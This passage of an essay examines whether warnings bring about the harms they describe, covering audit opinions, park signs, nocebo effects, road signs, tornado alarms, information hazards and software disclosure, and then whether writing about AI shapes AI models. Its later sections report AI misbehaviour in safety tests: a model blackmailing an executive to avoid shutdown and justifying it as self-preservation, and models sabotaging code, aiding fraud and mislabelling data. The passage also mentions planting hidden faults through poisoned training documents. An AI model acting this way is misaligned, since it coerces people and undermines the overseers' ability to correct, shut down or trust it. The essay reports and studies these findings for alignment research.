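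A week after the report, the British government ordered people to stay at home, so the condition attached to the figure never held. The lower death toll therefore does not prove the figure right. It also does not show how many lives the report saved, because people had already begun to avoid one another, other European countries had locked down, and ministers had other scientific advice.

### Finding a fair comparison

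Researchers who control a warning can assign it at random, as experimenters do with signs and cigarette packets. When they don't control it, they can look for warnings whose timing is unrelated to the danger. One American state displayed the number of road deaths on its motorway signs only in the week before a monthly committee meeting, and there is no obvious reason for roads to be more dangerous that week. Researchers can also compare districts that receive a new warning system early with districts that receive it later.

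Sometimes none of this is possible, as with auditors, who choose which companies to warn about and know things that outsiders do not. Researchers can then run a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they assume different amounts of hidden knowledge and calculate how large an effect would remain in each case. This produces a range of estimates, and a wider range means that the result depends more on the assumption.

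### Warnings that frighten lenders

An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can survive another year must say so in the company's accounts, in a statement called a *going-concern opinion*. The opinion can harm the company because banks may refuse to renew its loans and suppliers may demand cash, much as frightened depositors can ruin a bank.

Most companies avoid bankruptcy in the year after their auditor first issues a going concern opinion. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* covers 2,921 American companies that received their first such opinion between 1999 and 2015, of which 16.8 per cent entered bankruptcy within a year. This rate alone is little evidence of the warning's effect, because some of the bankrupt companies would have failed anyway, and some of the survivors may have survived because the opinion forced their managers to raise money or cut costs.

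Researchers often compare companies that received a going-concern opinion with other financially troubled companies that did not. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* reports that the first group went bankrupt more often, and treats the difference as a self-fulfilling effect. The difference grew around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting reform of 2002, but not during the global financial crisis. Carey and colleagues (2008) made a similar comparison in Australia and found no such effect. Neither result settles whether the opinions cause bankruptcies, because if two companies have equally bad accounts, an auditor will probably issue the opinion to the one whose managers seem to be hiding something.

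*Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (2021) addresses this problem with a sensitivity analysis. If auditors know a great deal that outsiders do not, their skill explains most of the link between their opinions and bankruptcies. The less they know beyond the published accounts, the more of the link must be due to the effect of the opinions themselves.

The analysis also assumes that an opinion never makes bankruptcy less likely, as stated in the abstract of *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, the version published in a statistics journal in 2023. This is a reasonable way to narrow estimates of how much damage auditors do, but it rules out self-defeating warnings from the start, so the study cannot show whether they exist. Going-concern opinions plausibly cause some bankruptcies, but these studies do not establish how many.

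### What a warning implies about other people

In the 1990s, Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona estimated that visitors were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month. Its signs said that the thefts came to 14 tons a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". The psychologist Robert Cialdini suspected that the signs encouraged theft by revealing how common it was.

*Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) reports a five-week test of this with 2,655 visitors. The researchers put marked pieces of wood along three paths, rotated four signs among the entrances, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile" of pieces that remorseful thieves had posted back.

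| What the sign told visitors | Pieces taken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

Visitors took wood at nearly five times the rate under the last sign as under the first. However, the numbers are small, and the statistical tests treat each piece taken as a separate event, even though one family could have taken several. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could also easily be due to chance.

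The experiment also had no path without a sign. This gap matters more for the warning effect, because nobody can tell from the figures whether the sign about past thefts led to more theft than no sign would have. A psychology textbook from Macmillan states that it did, but the 2006 paper reports no such comparison. The paper does support advice about wording, which is that a park sign about theft should ask visitors not to steal and avoid suggesting that everybody does.

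Warnings can also make a thing more attractive by suggesting that somebody wants to keep people away from it. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack asked students how much they would like to watch various violent programmes. Warning labels increased their interest, while labels that only described the content did not. This is fair evidence about students' curiosity but weaker evidence about harm, because the students rated programmes rather than choosing what to watch at home, and watching one is at most a step towards harm.

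Election forecasts can affect whether people vote by changing what they expect other voters to do. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of two points, the candidate has about an 84 per cent chance of winning. Readers who mistake the 84 per cent for a share of the vote will expect a landslide and may see no point in voting. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested this in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In one experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost them money but they earned money if their side won. Forecasts expressed as probabilities made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote.

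If such forecasts keep more of the favourite's supporters at home, they make the predicted win less likely, as in Chan's reversion model. Westwood and colleagues also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted. This is only a correlation, and people who care little about politics may both stay at home and assume that the result is settled. The game gives better evidence of causation, but a small payment is a poor substitute for people's reasons for voting. Nobody has shown that a forecast changed who won a national election.

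### Side effects and expectations

Doctors have to tell patients about side effects, and patients who expect side effects are more likely to notice them. Harm that comes from expectation is called the *nocebo effect*, the opposite of the placebo effect. *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 130 experiments that found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. If symptoms follow a bell curve, an average person in the nocebo group feels worse than about 70 per cent of the comparison group. But these experiments created expectations in many ways, not only through printed warnings.

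In a trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, in heart patients, some hospitals mentioned stomach trouble in their consent forms and others did not. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, patients who had read about stomach trouble showed a sixfold larger increase in stomach symptoms and in decisions to stop treatment. The trial assigned the drugs at random, but not the forms, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

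Reviews disagree about how consistent the effect is. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox* describes a consistent association between detailed warnings and reports of symptoms, even among people who took a placebo. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, which covers only experimental studies, reports more mixed results. Men with enlarged prostates reported more sexual side effects if their doctors had mentioned them, but emphasising the risks of acupuncture to people with back pain did not significantly increase their complaints. In most of the studies, the warning changed which symptoms people reported or what they blamed for them, and there was little sign of bodily damage.

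Statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, show how much suffering may come from expectation. For *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (2021), Howard, Wood and colleagues recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects. Each participant received twelve bottles, one a month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app.

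The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Howard and colleagues summarised this with a "nocebo ratio", the increase on the placebo divided by the increase on the statin:

(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90 per cent of the extra symptoms therefore came with taking any tablet, whether statin or placebo. The symptoms were bad enough that 23 people stopped a placebo month early and 26 stopped a statin month early. Six months after the trial, half of the participants were taking statins again.

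The trial does not show how the participants acquired their expectations. It randomised tablets rather than warnings, and everyone in it had already had a bad experience with statins, which may have mattered more than any leaflet. The 90 per cent figure also does not apply to everyone who takes statins. The researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each person, but some people's scores hardly changed on the statin, which made their ratios meaningless. A companion trial with 200 patients, which *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares with this one, also found similar muscle symptoms on statins and placebo. But it had no months without tablets, so it could not separate the effect of taking a tablet from ordinary aches.

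Some of the official warnings are probably wrong as well. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 trials in which 123,940 people took either a statin or a placebo without knowing which. It examined 66 side effects listed on statin labels, leaving out muscle problems and diabetes, which earlier work had established. Only four were significantly more common on the drug, and the differences were small. Each year, 0.30 per cent of people on statins had abnormal results on one type of liver test, compared with 0.22 per cent on the placebo. Memory problems, depression and poor sleep were not among the four.

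Reith and colleagues want statin labels revised, because needless worry may lead people to refuse or stop taking a drug that would have prevented a heart attack. Their study is very strong evidence about the drugs' effects, but it didn't measure how the labels affect patients, so the number of heart attacks that result from unnecessary warnings remains unknown.

One possible remedy is to tell patients about the nocebo effect. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a 2025 review of 21 controlled studies of this approach, whose results varied widely. In a headache experiment, the explanation reduced the symptoms people blamed on an inert tablet when measured at two minutes, but not at four days. In a trial with chemotherapy patients, it lowered a 70-point symptom score by about 4 points at the assessment planned for twelve weeks, but not at ten days. Thirty per cent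 of the patients dropped out. The method has the advantage that doctors need not conceal anything, but it is too early to rely on it.

### Death tolls on road signs

At least 27 American states have used electronic motorway signs to tell drivers how many people have died on the state's roads that year. Officials hoped the numbers would shock people into driving carefully. Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, found that the messages seem to have caused crashes in Texas.

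Operators tend to show death tolls on road signs when they have nothing more urgent to display, which is when the roads are relatively safe, so a simple comparison would have made the signs look useful. But from August 2012 Texas showed the toll mainly in the week before its transport commission's monthly meeting, so Hall and Madsen could compare the same stretch of road, at the same hour and on the same weekday, in different weeks of a month. They also checked whether the weeks before meetings had been unusual before the campaign began. With data on 886 signs from 2010 to 2017, they found 1.36 per cent more crashes in campaign weeks on the 10 kilometres of road after a sign. Allowing for signs that did not show the message when they should have, they estimated that displaying it increased crashes by 4.5 to 7.9 per cent.

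The researchers think the message distracts drivers when they need to concentrate. Several details fit this explanation. The increase in crashes was greater on complicated stretches of road and when the displayed death toll was higher, and it consisted of collisions between vehicles rather than single cars running off the road. When the death toll was in the lowest quarter of its range, the message seemed to reduce crashes. If this explanation is right, the warning did harm without giving anyone a false belief about the danger.

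Crashes rose by 2.0 per cent across the whole state in campaign weeks, which is more than the increase just after the signs, even though a distraction should matter most there. This may be because the estimates are imprecise, or because those weeks differ in some way that the researchers missed. According to Texas Standard's *Roadside messages to encourage safe driving may have opposite effect, study shows*, the state's transport department objected that the study had too many unknowns for firm conclusions, though it had already stopped showing the numbers.

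A second study, *Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021), suggests that the problem is how some signs display text, rather than safety messages in general. It examined 352 signs in Virginia, where the usual safety messages are slogans such as "Buckle Up For Safety". Crashes were no more common after these slogans than after ordinary messages such as travel times. They were more common when a sign alternated between two or more pages of text, which added about 1.5 per cent to the state's crashes in 2019. Drivers have to look for longer to read several pages, so this supports the idea that signs distract them, but the study gives no reason to think that slogans improve safety.

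Both studies compare one message with another, or with whatever the sign would otherwise have shown. Earlier research that Hall and Madsen cite found that signs about fog or slippery roads make drivers slow down. Those signs concern the road immediately ahead, and any driver can see what to do about it, whereas a total of 1,669 deaths across Texas gives drivers nothing they can act on in the next ten seconds.

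### Warnings that reduce harm

Some of the best experimental evidence that a warning can change dangerous behaviour comes from cigarette packets. For *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Noel Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to use packets with either pictures of smoking-related harm or only the usual text for four weeks. In the picture group, 40 per cent tried to quit, against 34 per cent in the text group. By the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, against 3.8 per cent of the text group. The smokers reported this themselves, four weeks is a short time, and many of those who stopped will have started again. Still, random assignment makes it hard to explain the difference by anything other than the pictures. Because the pictures cost almost nothing, a gain of two people in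 a hundred is worthwhile.

The evidence on tornadoes is less clear-cut, but it concerns deaths. In the 1990s the American weather service installed better radar, district by district. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2005), in *WSR-88D Radar, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35 to 60 per cent after installation, and the average notice from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. After allowing for the strength and path of each tornado, they estimated that deaths were 45 per cent lower and injuries 40 per cent lower. These are large reductions for four extra minutes and a moderate rise in coverage, and some of the effect may come from other improvements at around the same time. But the warnings very likely saved some lives, because people who hear a siren can take shelter.

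Official heat alerts have a poorer record. Kate Weinberger and colleagues (2018) compared days with alerts to similarly hot days without them in 20 American cities. They found a clear reduction in deaths, of about 4 per cent, only in Philadelphia. With 20 cities, one such result could be due to chance. But Philadelphia also did more than most cities to follow up its alerts, with a telephone line and visits to vulnerable people. An elderly person living alone without air conditioning may believe a heat warning but have no way to get cool.

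### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado arrives. Forecasters who judged the odds perfectly would still have this rate if they warned whenever the chance of a tornado was one in four. The worry is that people will learn to ignore the warnings.

Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. The analysis controlled for many differences between tornadoes and places, but false alarms do not occur at random, and places with more of them may be more dangerous for other reasons.

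Surveys cast doubt on the simplest explanation, that false alarms make people complacent. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that they overestimated the accuracy of the warnings. People's estimates of the false-alarm rate had no relation to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. If people do not notice how many alarms are false, it is hard to see how that number could affect their behaviour. But what people say about taking shelter may differ from what they do, and Simmons and Sutter counted actual casualties instead of relying on self-reports.

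*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment whose results fall between these positions. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. When the advice included many more false alarms, they followed it less and made worse decisions. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

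A false alarm therefore probably reduces a forecaster's credibility, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and the forecaster can limit the loss by stating a probability in the warning. The studies all concern frequent warnings whose accuracy people can eventually check, so they offer little guidance about a single warning of an unprecedented disaster. They also do not distinguish a storm that missed from a danger that people removed because of the warning, although the Year 2000 repairs suggest that the public may treat the two alike.

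### Which features of a warning matter

Warnings have worked best when they came with a clear action to take. Smokers can quit, people in a tornado's path can shelter, and drivers in fog can slow down. A running total of road deaths names no action, and a list of side effects mostly gives patients symptoms to look for. The Petrified Forest experiment in Arizona suggests that the request should also be direct and should not mention that other people ignore it. This pattern is plausible but tentative, because the studies also differ in their subjects, their countries and what they measured. Only the Petrified Forest experiment varied the wording while keeping the place and the temptation the same.

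The effect of a warning also depends on who can act on it and in whose interest. The obvious remedy for a lender that reads a going-concern opinion is to stop lending, which protects the lender but may cause the company to fail. A warning that states a remedy therefore may not be self-defeating if readers can use the remedy to pass the danger on to someone else.

Most of the effects are small. Death tolls on Texas road signs increased crashes by a per cent or two in the weeks they were displayed, and pictures on cigarette packets led about two more smokers in a hundred to stop for a week. Small effects can still matter when a warning reaches millions of people. Hall and Madsen estimate that the Texas signs caused 2,600 crashes and 16 deaths a year. The effects on tornado deaths and on the symptoms of people taking a placebo are larger, and in both cases what happens to a person depends largely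 on how that person responds.

An average can also hide a few large effects among many that are close to zero. A going-concern opinion may make no difference to a company with rich owners, or to one that has already run out of money, but be decisive for a company whose bank was about to renew its loan. The average across thousands of ordinary cases is therefore a weak guide to the effect of a single warning about a war or the collapse of a particular bank, which depends on how close its readers already are to changing course.

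## Can a warning teach the harm it describes?

Some people who read a warning would welcome the harm. Depositors who start a run would rather their bank survived, but a burglar who reads about the flaw in a common lock can use it to break in. The reaction function R(p) leaves this out because it depends only on how likely readers think the harm is. Two articles can give the same 20 per cent risk of burglary even if only one explains how to open the lock.

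The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what the reader receives:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Merely showing that something is possible can be enough to make others try it.
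- An *attention hazard* comes from drawing notice to something that is already public.
- A *template hazard* comes from an example that people imitate, sometimes without realising it.

Attention hazards matter most for warnings, because most warnings contain nothing secret. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a public debate about a country's worst weaknesses shortens the search. Secrecy can also attract attention. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, it became a bestseller. Bostrom doesn't estimate how often information does harm, and he is inclined to think that research into risks reduces them on balance.

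### What al-Qaeda noticed

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message about biological weapons to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent public worries about how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the message on one of two used computers he bought while covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001 (ArtsJournal, 2004), and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atif's office.

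This is the best-known example of an attention hazard, and in some ways it is good evidence, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna report that Zawahiri and his colleague started a weapons programme the following month, after studying Western books and journals. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax could devastate Washington.

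But the message is one man's account of how he came to notice biological weapons, and other accounts differ. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript, apparently by a member of al-Qaeda's ruling council, that describes a wish for weapons of mass destruction to deter the United States. A group with that aim might well have come across biological weapons without help from American officials.

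The message also does not show that the warnings made an attack more likely. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that the laboratories and papers found after the American invasion proved the group's interest was real. But the biological programme began with only $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the invasion forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. The same public alarm may also have led governments to guard dangerous materials better.

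Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, went well beyond the evidence when he wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2006) that hype about bioterrorism was "almost certainly the single major factor" in provoking terrorists' interest. Aum Shinrikyo had tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, four years before Cohen used a bag of sugar to warn about it. Leitenberg is more convincing when he complains that officials exaggerated what terrorists could do. The weapons caught Zawahiri's attention because they were supposedly easy to make, but al-Qaeda then found them hard to make. The exaggeration may have wasted some of the group's time, though it would be reckless to rely on that.

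### Publishing flaws in software

Software provides better evidence, because researchers find thousands of security flaws and can compare what happens after each one. Publishing a flaw informs both the company that can repair it and the criminals who can exploit it.

Publishing software flaws speeds up their repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a company's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent would cut customers' average wait from 100 days to 40.

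Disclosing a software flaw attracts attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These secret attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That is the largest increase rather than a typical one, and it starts from a very low base because attackers use a secret flaw sparingly to avoid discovery. Disclosure also gave the few victims of the secret attacks their first chance to defend themselves.

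Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) made a fairer comparison, between flaws that researchers published in full straight away and flaws that they first reported through more restricted channels. Immediate publication brought the first attack sooner, when fewer customers had a patch, and spread attacks to more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks.

Attackers can study even a patch to find the flaw it repairs. In a 2006 study that used decoy computers to count attacks, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that patching a flaw nobody had published caused a spike in attacks, which then died down. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

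Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company first and publish after a deadline, which presses the company to fix it without giving criminals a head start. This compromise works because a software company can often fix a flaw in weeks. It is much less useful for biological weapons, where the weakness is in the human body and a vaccine may take years.

### How writing about AI could shape an AI

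A warning may also provide a pattern of harm to something that has no prior wish to cause it. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text, including predictions that AI will deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in each document. To predict a story about a computer that discovers it is about to be shut down, the model has to learn what such computers usually do in stories. Models can also apply what they learn from one kind of text to another. After training on essays arguing that AI systems hide their intentions, a model may be more likely to write like an AI that hides its intentions when it has to speak as an AI.

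In the second stage, *post-training*, the developer trains the model to answer as a helpful assistant, building on whatever the model already associates with the words "AI assistant". This usually works well for ordinary conversations, but in a situation that post-training did not cover, the model may revert to the pattern it learned first. Researchers call a model *aligned* if it acts as its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else.

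Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then have a large company test them. In the comments, one reader proposed training a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it became more misaligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, but nobody knew whether the effect would stay strong if such documents were scattered through the pretraining text. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

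### The experiments of January 2026

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the only intended difference was what the text said about AI.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of forbidden terms to filter out documents about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This removed about 9 per cent of documents, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. They trained two further models on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which other AI systems had written in the form of research papers, news reports, stories and so on. AI systems facing a dangerous choice did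 the wrong thing in one set of these documents and the right thing in the other. The researchers also trained versions that received these documents only at the end of training, as half of the final billion tokens.

They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

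| Training text | Before post-training, covered questions | Before post-training, other questions | After post-training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI documents filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
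| Aligned examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points more often than the filtered model on the covered questions. Post-training reduced this gap to 4 points. Much more of the benefit from aligned examples remained. Even when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model with aligned examples throughout.

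The results for misaligned examples are harder to interpret. Adding them at the end had a large effect that partly survived post-training. But the model that had seen them throughout ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, at 27 per cent compared with 35 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a clear pattern of it. If they are right, early exposure to misaligned examples could be useful.

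These experiments give good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI, but much less evidence about the effect of warnings. The filter removed nearly everything about AI, including films, product news and praise, so the 14-point gap cannot be attributed to predictions of disaster. The added documents also described AI systems choosing to do harm and their reasons for it, whereas a typical warning is an argument that they might, with discussion of how to prevent it. Describing a danger does not seem to be enough to teach it, since in many of the *aligned* examples the AI also considered the harmful action before rejecting it.

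Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so the researchers could train each version only once, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models were far weaker than current commercial ones, and they chose between written options instead of acting. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, a now-standard part of post-training in which a model improves by earning rewards.

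### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for the same effect in them. In a 2025 test, its researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training had mostly failed to prevent this behaviour rather than encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools such as email. The model treated the unfamiliar test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with what it had learned about AI in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario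 had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if post-training had tied good behaviour to the name Claude.

The researchers then trained experimental models on new stories in which AI systems behaved well. None of the stories was written to address blackmail. Training on such stories together with documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

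Anthropic was blunter in its public summary. It said it believed the original source of the blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*. Elon Musk asked whether this was the fault of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and then added "Maybe me too", as Thubron (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*.

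The research does not support blaming either man. Kutasov and colleagues inferred that science fiction was the cause. They did not test this by removing the science fiction and training Claude again, which is roughly what the January experiment did with its small models. Training on good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories did not cause the problem. The researchers also reduced misbehaviour almost to zero with a small set of conversations in which people asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, so changing what the model had learned from fiction was not the only solution. In October 2026 the news site Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause. It noted that the pretraining data for later Claude models may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

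### How much do warnings add?

Even if text about AI affects models, warnings make up a small part of it. Popular culture has many stories about murderous computers, and one commenter on Turner's essay doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of other tokens. The late-stage versions in the January experiment used 500 million tokens of artificial documents, equivalent to about 125,000 essays of 3,000 words. One researcher who decides not to publish an essay changes very little, and people lose whatever they would have learned from it.

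The volume of text may not be the right measure, though. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden fault in models of very different sizes. But the fault was narrow (a rare phrase made the model produce gibberish), so the result is a poor guide to something as broad as a model's character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a better reason to take expert writing seriously. Most text about existing chatbots shows them behaving well, but discussions of future superintelligent systems concentrate on misalignment, and a much more capable model might fit the description of those systems better than that of a chatbot. According to the paper, this will probably matter less if AI develops gradually, because each generation will leave a record of its actual behaviour for the next.

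Another objection is that models might learn to misbehave without stories. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model justified blackmail by arguing that shutdown would permanently end its ability to serve its assigned purpose. It may have picked up that argument from its training text, but it could also have worked it out itself. Not all failures resemble science fiction, either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and mislabelled data.

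If misbehaviour would appear anyway, text about it might only make it appear sooner. Warnings would then increase misbehaviour over the next year or two but have close to no effect over a longer period. Earlier misbehaviour is not always worse, because a weak model that attempts blackmail in a test gives its developers a chance to correct the problem before they build a stronger one.

### Filtering, marking and adding text

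The most obvious remedy is for developers to filter gloomy documents out of the training text. In the January experiment, filtering helped before post-training but made only a small difference afterwards. A model trained on no text about AI misbehaviour may also be less useful for preventing it. On personality questions, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor grasp of how an AI should behave. They still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model detect when it is being monitored.

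Filters also have to identify the right documents. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a method in which an AI system examines training examples and predicts what kinds of misalignment they will cause. The system flagged problematic examples that a classifier based on a leading AI model missed. Removing the flagged examples usually improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The experiments used post-training examples, which are far fewer than pretraining documents.

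Developers could instead keep the documents and mark them. In *conditional pretraining*, they label each document by the behaviour it shows, and later have the model generate text only under the good label. In *gradient routing*, they confine what the model learns from marked documents to one part of the network, which they can then switch off. Both would preserve knowledge that filtering destroys, but the January experiment tested neither. Website owners can also ask AI companies not to collect their pages, though a company may ignore the request and other sites may copy the text.

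Adding documents about well-behaved AI is the approach with the strongest evidence so far. Without any filtering, it reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent before post-training. Combining it with filtering reduced them to 4 per cent, but most of that extra benefit disappeared after post-training. The added documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

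The kind of document seems to matter. Tice and colleagues had little success with ordinary fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, while Anthropic's stories worked well. Anthropic's models were more capable and its stories described the characters' reasoning in detail, but nobody has tested which difference was responsible. Later training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can also make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, and Tice and colleagues found that using their aligned documents earlier in training did not prevent this.

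## How have rivals and governments responded to AI developers' warnings?

Some of the first people to take warnings about superintelligence seriously went on to build AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in building the systems he warned about, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors would consider artificial general intelligence, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

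This is partly true. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that nobody was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December. Altman was reasoning like the countries in Tan's race, which don't treat a danger as a reason to hold back if it will come no matter who wins.

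But the technology also attracted companies and researchers for reasons other than the warnings. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after DeepMind's software had taught itself to play Atari games. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. He already knew the warnings, as shown by a 62-page debate about them between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others from October 2013, part of which the blogger Scott Alexander reproduces in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The early warnings probably affected who built advanced AI and may have brought it forward, but once the technology worked, investors would very likely have funded it without them.

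### Holding back GPT-2 and launching GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

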